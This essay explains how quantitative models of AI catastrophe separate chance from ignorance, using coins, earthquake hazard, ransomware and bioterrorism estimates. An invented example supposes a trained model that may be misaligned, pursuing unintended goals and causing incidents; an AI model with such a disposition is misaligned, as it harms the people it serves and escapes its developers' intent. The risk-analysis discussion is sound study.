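# Chance or ignorance: classifying the inputs of quantitative models of AI catastrophe

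## Two kinds of uncertainty in a risk model

Analysts use a quantitative risk model to estimate how likely a harmful event is, and how much harm it would do, when there are too few past cases to estimate these directly. They break the event into smaller parts, put a number on each part and combine the numbers. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, and the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was its first large-scale use on a complex system. Researchers now build such models for catastrophes that advanced AI systems might cause or help people cause, including large cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over a system. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks developers for "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define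 the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what qualifies.

Their report, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, splits the work into two tasks. Scenario building traces a causal path from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to the steps along that path. The division goes back at least to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers are listed in a table with one row for each scenario.

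Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give a worked version for AI. In each scenario they estimate how often someone or something sets the chain of events going, how probable it is that the chain runs to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. Multiplied together, the three give an expected harm:

expected harm per year = (attempts per year) × (probability that an attempt succeeds) × (harm per success)

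For misuse, they split the number of attempts further, into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, and they split the probability of success into steps. One of their scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business by criminals who have no help from AI. For three of the steps, the researchers' best guesses were 50% for running the attacker's code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights, and 90% for collecting confidential files, each assuming the earlier steps had worked. An attack that required only these three steps would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%.

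An input is any quantity or event in such a model that needs a number. The numbers would ideally come from records of past incidents or from tests close to real conditions, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that for AI the records are lacking and realistic tests are impractical. Modelers therefore rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their estimates, and ask for a range as well as a best guess. The estimate for running the code was 50%, with a range of 20% to 90% and a note that the source material was weak. Murray and colleagues carry such ranges through to the result with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times over draws a random value for every input and calculates the result.

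That one input contains two kinds of uncertainty. Some attackers get their code to run and others fail, because skill and defenses vary from case to case. The average success rate across all those cases is also unknown, and the range from 20% to 90% expresses uncertainty about that average.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. Nobody knows how it will land, and examining the coin beforehand would not help. Now suppose the coin has landed and is hidden under the tosser's hand. The result is fixed, and anyone could learn it by looking. Most people would put 50% on heads in both situations, though only the first outcome still depends on chance.

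Before a coin is tossed, uncertainty about how it will land is aleatory, from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice. Aleatory uncertainty concerns how a repeatable process will turn out on a given occasion, which the model treats as chance. Once the coin has landed but is still covered, the uncertainty is epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something already fixed, such as a constant, a fact about a system, or which of several models is right. Analysts dispute whether the distinction exists in the world or only in the model, but the definitions can be applied within a given model whichever view is correct.

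Real decisions often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Bin Laden was either inside or not, and the planners did not know which. Whether the raid would succeed depended largely on how events unfolded that night. The planners needed a probability for each question and could have written both in the same form.

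The two kinds of uncertainty differ in what research can do about them. An appendix on uncertainty in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Testing can improve an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even with a good estimate, nobody can tell whether a false alarm will come today, and the main remedy is a better detector. The appendix also cautions that research into an epistemic question can leave people less certain, by revealing a source of error they had not considered.

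In ordinary speech, "probability" covers both cases, and Kaplan and Garrick blamed this double use for most of the confusion in two centuries of argument about what probability means. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. Because "probability" still has both meanings elsewhere, "credence" is less likely to be misread as a term for degree of belief.

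A frequency is the share of occasions on which an event happens, or the number of times it happens per unit of time, in a stated population, called the reference population. A frequency is incomplete without one, because "one percent of attempts succeed" could be true of amateurs but not of intelligence services. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It needs no reference population, since the claim can be about a one-time event or something already settled.

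The meaning of a credence is less obvious than the meaning of a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick explain a credence of 0.632 with a lottery basket that holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone mixes the basket well and draws a coupon blindfolded. By convention, a person's confidence that the number will be 632 or lower is 0.632. Someone who gives a horse a credence of 0.632 of winning tomorrow's race is as confident that the horse will win as that the coupon will be 632 or lower. People thus measure credences on a scale set by frequencies, which is why a frequency of 2% and a credence of 2% look identical on paper.

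### A coin of unknown bias

Many inputs combine the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, a workshop might make two sorts of bent coin that look alike, one landing heads on 20% of tosses and the other on 80%. A person who picks up a coin has no reason to favor either sort, so gives each a credence of one half. The coin's bias is an unknown constant, since it stays the same from toss to toss but the person doesn't know its value. The result of each toss is still a matter of chance.

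The probability of heads on the first toss is an average over the two possible biases, weighted by the credence in each:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and we think each is equally likely. We should be 50% confident that the first toss will land heads, just as we would be with a fair coin. Over a thousand tosses, though, the fair coin will land heads about 500 times, and the bent coin either about 200 or about 800 times. For the bent coin, 50% is the right level of confidence about the first toss, but not the frequency of heads over many tosses.

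Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls this arrangement "probability of frequency". It is one of three ways of stating a likelihood that he distinguishes. An analyst can give a frequency for something that repeats, but only a degree of confidence for a single venture, such as a mission to Mars. If a process could repeat but nobody has run the trials, it has an unknown frequency, and the analyst assigns degrees of confidence to the possible values. Kaplan thought this last format the most general and the most useful. It fits the ransomware step well because the average success rate is a frequency, and the range from 20% to 90% expresses uncertainty about its value.

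The bent coin has the simplest possible spread, with half the credence on 20% and half on 80%. Specialists disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty such a split contains. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a proposed set of axioms under which a belief divided between just two values counts as almost no epistemic uncertainty, since every other value has been ruled out. That would seem odd to anyone about to bet on the coin. We don't need to measure the uncertainty in this split to see that it is epistemic.

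### An invented example with two branches

Models of AI catastrophe have the same structure. The following example illustrates it with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A company offers one AI model to the public. In the misuse branch, people make 20 attempts a year to use the model for a serious attack. 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $50 million of harm. We assume the analyst knows these figures, perhaps from a long record, so the only uncertainty is which attempts will succeed and when.

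The other branch concerns misalignment, a trained model's disposition to pursue goals its developers did not intend, in ways that could cause serious harm. The analyst has a 10% credence that this model is misaligned. If it is, there is a 20% chance of an incident each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. If it is not, there are no incidents of this kind.

| Branch | Input | Invented value | What the number is |
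|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attempts | 20 a year | Frequency |
| Misuse | Attempts that succeed | 1% | Frequency |
| Misuse | Harm per success | 50 million dollars | Amount |
| Misalignment | The model has a harmful disposition | 10% | Credence |
| Misalignment | Incident in a given month, if it has | 20% | Frequency |
| Misalignment | Incident in a given month, if it has not | 0% | Frequency |

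In the example, training is over and the model either has the disposition or lacks it, just as the covered coin already shows heads or tails. The 10% expresses uncertainty about which is true, not how often the model misbehaves or what share of the company's models is misaligned. Treating the disposition as either present or absent is a simplification. A real model's dispositions might come in degrees or change with the setting, and then the 10% would need a more careful reading.

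The chance of a misalignment incident in the first month follows in one line:

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0% = 2%

A second system, by contrast, is known from long experience to have an incident in 2% of months. An insurer should charge the same premium to cover either system for the first month alone, if the payout is the same. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of a method for assessing earthquake hazard, likewise argues that a rational person should bet the same way on the coin before and after the toss, as long as the result stays hidden.

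The two systems are still very different. In Kaplan's format, the system with the long record has all the credence on a monthly failure frequency of 2%. The possibly misaligned model has 90% of the credence on a frequency of zero and 10% on a frequency of 20%. Its frequency cannot be 2%, which is only the weighted average of the two possibilities. A reader who sees only the average cannot recover either description.

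Kaplan and Garrick objected to single numbers for a related reason. Multiplying probability by consequence, they noted, equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wanted a curve showing the probability of each level of damage, and a family of such curves to show the analyst's uncertainty about the curve itself. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations, although the theory is well understood.

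Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty in the 2% figure does no harm when the figure covers one system over one month, but it causes problems when the company extends the figure to more systems or later months. If the company runs copies of its model for a thousand customers, it has to decide whether it faces a thousand separate risks or one risk that all the copies share. After six months without an incident, it has to decide whether 2% is still the right figure for the next month.

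The two branches also don't cover every way an AI system could do harm. Jackson and colleagues report the concern that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. An analyst who wants to account for the other scenarios must put a number on pathways nobody has described, and it is far from clear whether that number should be a frequency or a credence.

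The kind of uncertainty can also matter to the decision. The bettor in the panel's example has no reason to care which kind surrounds the coin, because he has to bet at once and cannot look. A company that can delay a release and test its model first has an option that the bettor lacks, and the value of that option depends on whether there is already a fact for the test to uncover.

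## Is the distinction in the world or in the model?

A tossed coin obeys ordinary mechanics. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that someone who knew the coin's exact speed, spin and height as it left the thumb could predict the result better than chance. For that observer, uncertainty about the toss was ignorance, like uncertainty about the covered coin. Specialists disagree about how much chance would remain if observers knew everything.

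Some hold that some real chance would remain. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing that anyone could measure beforehand determines when a radioactive atom will decay. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, count this randomness as irreducible by physical law and contrast it with a die roll, which is random only relative to a model that omits the microscopic details. Engineers often extend real chance much further. Li and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study, including variation in its materials and loads, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. That is harder to defend, because wind loads and concrete strength resemble a die roll more than radioactive decay, as do most inputs of an AI risk model. Whether a ransomware attack works depends on passwords, software versions and the attacker's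 skill, all of which somebody could in principle check. Quantum mechanics supports the claim that some chance is real, but it does little to help classify these inputs.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. An engineer designing a tower can have the soil tested but has no way to learn more about next winter's strongest gust, so uncertainty about the soil is epistemic and uncertainty about the gust is aleatory. A label can also change during a project. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, recount the argument that an uncertainty can count as epistemic while someone is investigating it, become aleatory when the investigator stops, and become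 epistemic again if somebody thinks of a new test.

This criterion has an awkward consequence for facts that nobody can check. Suppose a trained AI model either has a harmful disposition or lacks it, and no existing test can determine which. A modeler who sees no way to reduce the uncertainty would have to call it aleatory. The modeler might then treat each copy of the AI model as an independent random draw, although either all the copies have the disposition or none do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts who misjudge the kind of uncertainty may overlook this dependence. Modelers would avoid this mistake if they based the label only on whether the fact is already fixed.

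The mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Morris DeGroot held that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. They regarded "chance" as a convenient word for ignorance of details too fine to track. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2017) contrast this subjectivist position with the frequentist one, that all probabilities are aleatory. They consider both inadequate for seismologists, who need to express ignorance about quantities they also treat as random.

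### Earthquake shaking as a test case

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often per year the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Seismologists combine a model of where and how often earthquakes occur with a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking from factors like an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Recorded shaking scatters widely around the predictions, and modelers have to decide how much of the scatter to treat as chance.

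Earthquake modelers traditionally treated all the scatter in ground shaking as chance. Most regions had few recordings, so modelers pooled data from many places and assumed the same median and scatter throughout a broad tectonic category. Seismologists call this the ergodic assumption. According to *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (2021), a decade of new instruments has shown that shaking differs systematically with the location of the site and of the earthquake. For example, a basin of soft sediment might shake harder than the regional average every time. Under the ergodic assumption, modelers count the excess as chance, even though it would recur in the next earthquake.

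Newer, non-ergodic models include a separate adjustment for each location. The adjustment is an unknown constant, and including it leaves less scatter around the prediction. In *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021), the aleatory standard deviation is about 30 to 35% smaller than in the corresponding ergodic models. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is therefore about 42 to 49% of its old size. Because the variances of independent sources of scatter add up, this implies that more than half of the variance seismologists had attributed to chance came from lasting differences between places.

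The smaller scatter matters most for rare, violent shaking. Suppose the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, and seismologists know that a site matches the regional average. In the ergodic model, shaking three standard deviations above the median has a probability of about 1 in 740 in any given earthquake. With a standard deviation 30% smaller, the same shaking is 4.3 standard deviations above the median, and its probability falls to roughly 1 in 100,000.

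Few sites are that well understood. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) explains that modelers can estimate the local adjustment and reduce its uncertainty where instruments have recorded past earthquakes. In remote areas nobody knows the adjustment, so variation that used to count as chance is now classified as epistemic uncertainty. The rock is the same under both models, and seismologists have only changed how much of it they describe.

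Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) wrote *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a set of guidelines for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other sponsors. They insisted that analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart at every stage and show users the epistemic part in full. The National Academies panel that compared bets before and after a coin toss made that comparison while reviewing these guidelines. It estimated that analysts who followed them would spend much, if not most, of their effort on handling uncertainty, and it doubted that the separation was clear enough to justify the work.

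The panel's main example was a site in the eastern United States. An analyst can model earthquakes there as occurring at random across a zone at a constant average rate, or as coming from an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation and state of stress. Because so little is known about the faults, the two models give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard, but far more of the uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model.

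Invented numbers show why this bothered the panel. Suppose that under the random-zone model the analyst is sure that damaging shaking has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Under the fault model, the analyst has a 20% credence that an active fault lies nearby, which would make the annual chance 4%, and an 80% credence that there is none, which would make it 0.25%. The average is unchanged:

0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 0.25% = 1%

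The median of the analyst's beliefs, however, is 1% under the random-zone model and 0.25% under the fault model. Someone who designs a building to the median hazard would therefore plan for a hazard four times as high under the random-zone model, even though the evidence is the same.

The committee had conceded that the division was "somewhat arbitrary". The panel went further, concluding that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. It agreed that the labels become more stable once analysts settle on a class of models, but if a decision depends on the labels, the analysts must also justify their choice of class. The panel still found the committee's approach very useful at one stage, when experts compare rival models and need to know every source of doubt about them.

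### De Finetti's theorem

The committee cited a theorem of de Finetti's as a theoretical foundation for the distinction. The choice is surprising because de Finetti thought there was only one kind of uncertainty. His theorem shows how someone who rejects objective chance can still use a model with two levels, a frequency and a credence about that frequency.

The theorem starts from a judgment about order. A person regards a series of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable if the order of the outcomes carries no information. The probability of any particular sequence then depends only on how many successes it contains. For three tosses, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. If the person would make the same judgment about a series of any length, de Finetti proved that the person's probabilities must have this form:

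P(a given sequence with k successes in n trials) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here θ is a possible long-run frequency of success, and F is a distribution of credence over the possible frequencies. If every trial succeeds independently with probability θ, the sequence has probability θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages that probability over all values of θ, weighted by credence. The person therefore bets exactly like someone who believes that there is an unknown frequency and that the trials are independent given that frequency.

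For the bent coin, F puts half the credence on 20% and half on 80%, and the integral reduces to a sum of two terms. The probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is:

0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34

The probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.34 for the bent one. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for either coin, so after one head the probability of another is still 50% for the fair coin but 0.34 / 0.5, or 68%, for the bent one. The tosses of the bent coin are exchangeable but not independent, because each one is evidence about the bias.

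The theorem also works in the other direction. If someone states betting odds on sequences of tosses without mentioning a bias, and those odds are exchangeable for sequences of every length, then the odds determine F completely. We can therefore derive both the frequency level and the credence level from beliefs about observable events, without assuming that the coin has an objective chance of landing heads.

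A believer in objective chance can reply that people judge the tosses exchangeable only because they already think the coin has a stable chance. That may well be how people reason, and the theorem does not refute it. But both sides calculate the same probabilities, so a risk analyst can use the two levels without settling the dispute.

The theorem needs a long series. Suppose someone shuffles one red card and one black card and deals both. Red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the order carries no information, yet the formula fails. It can give red-red zero probability only if θ is 0, and black-black zero probability only if θ is 1, so it cannot do both. The formula holds approximately if the outcomes are the beginning of a much longer exchangeable series.

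The theorem also requires that the order of the outcomes be uninformative. If attackers learn from their failures, later attempts succeed more often than early ones, and an analyst who treats the attempts as exchangeable will miss the trend. The theorem doesn't apply to a one-time question, such as whether a particular model has a harmful disposition, because there is no series of outcomes.

The National Academies panel thought the theorem irrelevant to whether analysts need the distinction, because it shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty but not how to separate them in practice or make decisions with them. That is a fair objection to using the theorem as a procedure. Exchangeability still helps in deciding what counts as chance, and Marzocchi and Jordan use it to define aleatory variability. In their approach, an analyst first specifies a series of observations whose order is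 uninformative. The analyst's uncertainty is then about the frequency in that series.

### Objections from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same two terms for uncertainty in a model's predictions, though they usually write "aleatoric" instead of "aleatory". Some now want to replace the pair. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) that researchers have given the two words too many meanings. "Aleatoric" has referred to the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, and a quantity computed from the model's own probabilities, which may not match either spread.

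Their replacement begins with a decision and a loss function, which gives the cost of each action under each outcome. Uncertainty is the loss a person expects from the best action available on present beliefs. Some of that loss would disappear with more data:

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited data

A forecaster predicting the next toss of the bent coin has to name a number between 0 and 1, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the loss is the square of the error. The best forecast is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. After seeing unlimited tosses of the same coin, the forecaster would know whether its bias was 20% or 80%, and the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 either way. So 0.09 of the original 0.25 is reducible and 0.16 is not. For a coin known to be fair, the whole 0.25 is irreducible.

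The answer depends on which data the forecaster can collect. Suppose the forecaster already knows that the workshop makes equal numbers of each sort of coin, but can toss only the other coins. The forecaster would learn nothing about this coin from those tosses, so none of the 0.25 would be reducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore require an analyst to state the loss function, the method of learning from data, and the policy for gathering data, which together make the split well defined.

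They also doubt that the limit of unlimited data should matter much in practice, and would rather estimate how much a realistic amount of data would reduce the expected loss. One more toss of the bent coin would reduce it by about 0.03, roughly a third of the reduction from unlimited tosses. They found that even in very simple experiments with exact calculations, a popular measure of "epistemic" uncertainty could be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction when data were scarce.

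Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the definitions themselves, listing seven schools of thought whose principles conflict. For instance, a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error no matter how much data we collect. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line could do better, while another calls it epistemic because a curve would remove it. Seismologists face the same choice when they decide whether to model each location separately.

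In their other example, a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user hasn't mentioned. The uncertainty is reducible if the chatbot can first ask which country the user means, but not if it must answer at once. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for labeling this kind of ambiguity aleatoric while proposing to remove it by asking the user. In their own framework, epistemic uncertainty is whatever the available experiments could reduce, and the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is clear only within a stated model.

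Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which automatic estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is strong evidence against relying on software to split the uncertainty in a neural network's prediction into two parts. It is less relevant to a risk model in which an analyst writes down a frequency and a credence separately, since nobody has to extract them from a single prediction. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms for conveying a method's rough purpose and for choosing training data, as long as researchers define them.

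### Three questions for labeling an input

The labels can depend on a modeling choice without being arbitrary, just as the distance to the next town depends on where one starts measuring but has a right answer once the starting point is settled. Liou and Abrahamson (2023) make this argument about earthquakes in *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. They acknowledge that a simpler model has more aleatory variability, but argue that the classification is no longer ambiguous once seismologists have chosen how much to simplify. Even specialists mean different things by the terms, according to Stafford in *Variability and Uncertainty in Empirical Ground-Motion Prediction*, who partly blames loosely framed definitions.

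An analyst has to state a risk model's reference population, assessment date and level of detail. The workshop coins show why the population matters. If someone tosses one bent coin repeatedly, its bias is an unknown constant. If they pick a new coin at random for every toss, the bias varies from toss to toss, and the long-run frequency of heads is 50%, provided the workshop makes equal numbers of each sort. An analyst would assign heads 50% on the first toss in both cases, but by the thousandth toss of a single coin, the analyst could estimate its bias from the earlier results.

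The date matters because facts become settled. A company cannot inspect its next model's dispositions until it has trained that model. The level of detail matters for the ransomware attack. An analyst who considers all small and medium-sized businesses together treats differences in their defenses as chance, while one who models a single business treats its defenses as a fact to find out.

The analyst still chooses the level of detail, and that choice affects how readers should interpret a range of uncertainty. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, warn that when a model is highly simplified, the true hazard at a site will generally not lie within the stated epistemic range. The range describes uncertainty about a regional average, and the soft basin may be far from average. Similarly, the range of 20% to 90% for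 running the attacker's code describes uncertainty about an average across businesses, so a company with excellent defenses could face a rate well below 20% without contradicting the estimate.

The following procedure for labeling an input is a synthesis of these arguments, not a published test.

1. **What repeats?** Name the cases over which the outcome varies, such as tosses, earthquakes or attempts. If a quantity keeps the same value across all of them, it is an unknown constant and its uncertainty is epistemic.
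2. **Does one outcome bear on the next?** If learning the result of one case would change the probability for the next, the cases may share an unknown constant, and the model needs a credence about that constant as well as a frequency. If the order also matters, the analyst has to model the trend or divide the population. If neither is true, the remaining variation is aleatory.
3. **Could a study finished before the decision settle it?** If so, the uncertainty is epistemic and the study may be worth its cost. If not, the analyst should ask why. A study may fail because nothing is settled yet, or because the fact exists but is out of reach. A fact out of reach is still epistemic, since every case that depends on it will turn out accordingly.

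The table applies the questions to the coins, the soft basin and the invented AI company, whose analyst knew the success rate of misuse attempts.

| Quantity | What repeats | Does one outcome bear on the next? | Could a study settle it in time? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss of a fair coin | Tosses | No | No | Aleatory |
| Bias of one bent coin | Tosses of that coin | Yes | Yes, with enough tosses | Epistemic |
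| Basin's difference from average shaking | Earthquakes felt there | Yes | Only with enough recordings | Epistemic |
| Success of the next misuse attempt | Attempts | No | No | Aleatory |
| Harmful disposition of one trained model | Months of use | Yes | Depends on the tests | Epistemic |

The answers depend on the simplifications in each example. If the company's analyst did not know the success rate, each misuse attempt would be evidence about it, and that row would need a second, epistemic entry for the rate. The last row would be harder to fill in for a model the company has not yet trained, because the analyst would first have to decide whether training runs form a population. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013), a paper by nuclear engineers, addresses whether relabeling an input would also change a decision.

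## How often misuse is attempted and how often it succeeds

In the invented example, people make 20 misuse attempts a year and 1% of them succeed. Of all the inputs in an AI risk model, attempts and successes look most like frequencies, because many people can try much the same thing many times. Statisticians often describe such events with a Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, then:

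P(k events in a year) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

With a rate of 20, there would be between 12 and 29 attempts in about 95% of years. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened to the others, the successes also follow a Poisson process, with a rate of 20 × 1% = 0.2 a year. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance of none:

P(at least one success in a year) = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

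If each success does $50 million of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year, although 82% of years would have none. Five years in a row without a success would not be unusual, since the probability is e^(−1), or 37%.

These results hold only if the rate is constant, the attempts are comparable, and their outcomes are independent. Real attackers violate all three assumptions.

### Attackers and defenders respond

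Political violence comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, according to figures cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). This report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimates the risk that individuals or very small groups will deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti warns that heavy media coverage or a single shocking event could inspire copycats, so the past rate may be a poor guide to the next decade.

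Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, became rarer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), also for GovAI, describes how individual hackers regularly launched major worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made such attacks too difficult for most of them. An average rate across both periods would be too low for the early years and too high for the later ones.

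AI could change both the number of attempts and their success rate. In the invented example, doubling the success rate alone would raise expected successes from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. If the better odds also attracted twice as many attempts, expected successes would rise to 0.8 a year. Righetti includes this effect in a hypothetical scenario where AI makes many more people capable of an attack. He doubles the rate at which people outside the most expert group try, reasoning that more would try if they expected to succeed. Repeating his calculation with his central estimates gives an annual chance of an epidemic of about 0.7% without the doubling and 1.1% with it.

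A model that multiplies separate estimates can miss how attackers and defenders react to successful attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models at the research organization SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Critics of this approach object that a very profitable attack could attract far more attackers than originally estimated. Heavy losses would also push defenders to spend more, and attackers would run out of easy targets. These critics would rather ask specialists to estimate the total annual damage directly, so that the specialists can account for these reactions.

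Defenders of the detailed models reply that narrow questions are easier to think about. Specialists asked only for a total may each imagine a different scenario, and nobody can then see why their answers differ. A modeler could add a link between profit and the number of attempts, but would have to ask the same specialists how strong the link is, and they may know even less about that. The critics answer that if specialists agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modeler combined the factors, and multiplying the factors into one figure hides that disagreement.

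The critics are probably right about profitable attacks, since profit links the factors so closely. But a direct estimate also depends on how well the specialist can foresee the reactions, and there is little evidence that anyone can. Halstead and Righetti collected both kinds of estimate for worms, partly because a systematic gap between them could reveal disagreement about the model's structure. They also limited their model to the first major attack, because they thought it might either prompt defenders to improve security or encourage imitators.

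Specialists seem least sure about the inputs most exposed to these reactions. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attempts, than for probabilities. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no upper limit.

### An average over unlike attackers

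A success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance. It could also mean that one attempt in 20 comes from a skilled attacker with a 20% chance, and the other 19 have no chance. In both cases, the company expects 0.2 successes a year and has an 18% chance of at least one, as long as skilled and unskilled attempts keep arriving at random in these proportions.

If the company added a safeguard that stopped every unskilled attempt, attempts would fall by 95% but the number of successes would not change. Some respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey similarly expected safeguards on AI models to hinder mainly less skilled attackers, while more sophisticated ones could get around them.

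Differences in skill also matter when a modeler divides an attack into steps. Suppose 10% of attackers pass each of two steps 55% of the time, and the rest pass each step 5% of the time. The average success rate is 10% at either step, and multiplying the averages gives 1% for the whole attack. The correct figure is more than three times as high:

0.10 × 55% × 55% + 0.90 × 5% × 5% = 3.25%

Most of the attackers who reach the second step are skilled, so their success rate there is well above 10%. A modeler can avoid the error by estimating how likely people who have passed the first step are to pass the second. Righetti does this by separating success under laboratory conditions from success against practical obstacles. He uses his judgment to raise the second rate, because people who manage the first are probably unusually able or determined.

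According to the median answers of specialists he surveyed, only about 15% of would-be attackers would persist for six months. Among attackers with a science or engineering degree but no specialist training, those who persisted that long would account for about 85% of laboratory successes.

### One technique, many attackers

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that the U.S. National Security Agency had developed for breaking into software. Within two months, North Korea had used them in a destructive worm called WannaCry, and Russia had used them in another called NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. By their estimates, no other data-damaging worm since 2009 has caused $1 billion or more. They calculate that if the rate was constant, the annual probability of such an attack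 was about 13%.

Two attacks falling at random within 16 years would land within two months of each other only about 2% of the time. The leak explains why these two did, and it also makes 13% hard to accept as an annual probability. Only one of the 16 years, or about 6%, had an attack of this size, so 13% is better read as the average number of attacks per year.

A shared technique can have the same effect in the invented example. Suppose that in 90% of years no useful technique is circulating and 0.5% of attempts succeed. In the other 10% of years, someone publishes one and 5.5% of attempts succeed. The average is still 1%, so the company still expects 0.2 successes a year.

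| | Success rate always 1% | Success rate depends on a shared technique |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 15% |
| Chance of three or more | About 1 in 870 | About 1 in 100 |

The shared technique makes a harmless year slightly more likely and a very bad year almost nine times as likely. An analyst deciding how much money to reserve for a bad year therefore has to account for it, although one interested only in average harm can ignore it.

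### Many incidents or almost none

So far the analyst has known the average rate. In practice someone has to estimate it, and the quality of the estimate depends mainly on how many events there have been. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe credence about a Poisson rate. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like a number of events and a number of years of observation. After n new events in T years, the analyst adds them on:

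gamma(a, b) becomes gamma(a + n, b + T), with an average of (a + n) / (b + T)

The table shows what an analyst should believe after 30 years of records if they start with a = 1 and b close to zero, which treats all rates as equally plausible.

| Events in 30 years | Average estimate of the annual rate | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.0017 to 0.10 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.012 to 0.16 | 13 |
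| 2 | 0.10 | 0.027 to 0.21 | 8 |
| 600 | 20.0 | 18.7 to 21.4 | 1.1 |

With 600 events, the analyst knows the rate to within about 7%, and most of the uncertainty about next year's count comes from chance. With no events, the true rate could be one event in ten years or one in about 600 years. Chance will still decide whether an event happens next year, but ignorance of the rate is by far the largest source of uncertainty about the size of the risk.

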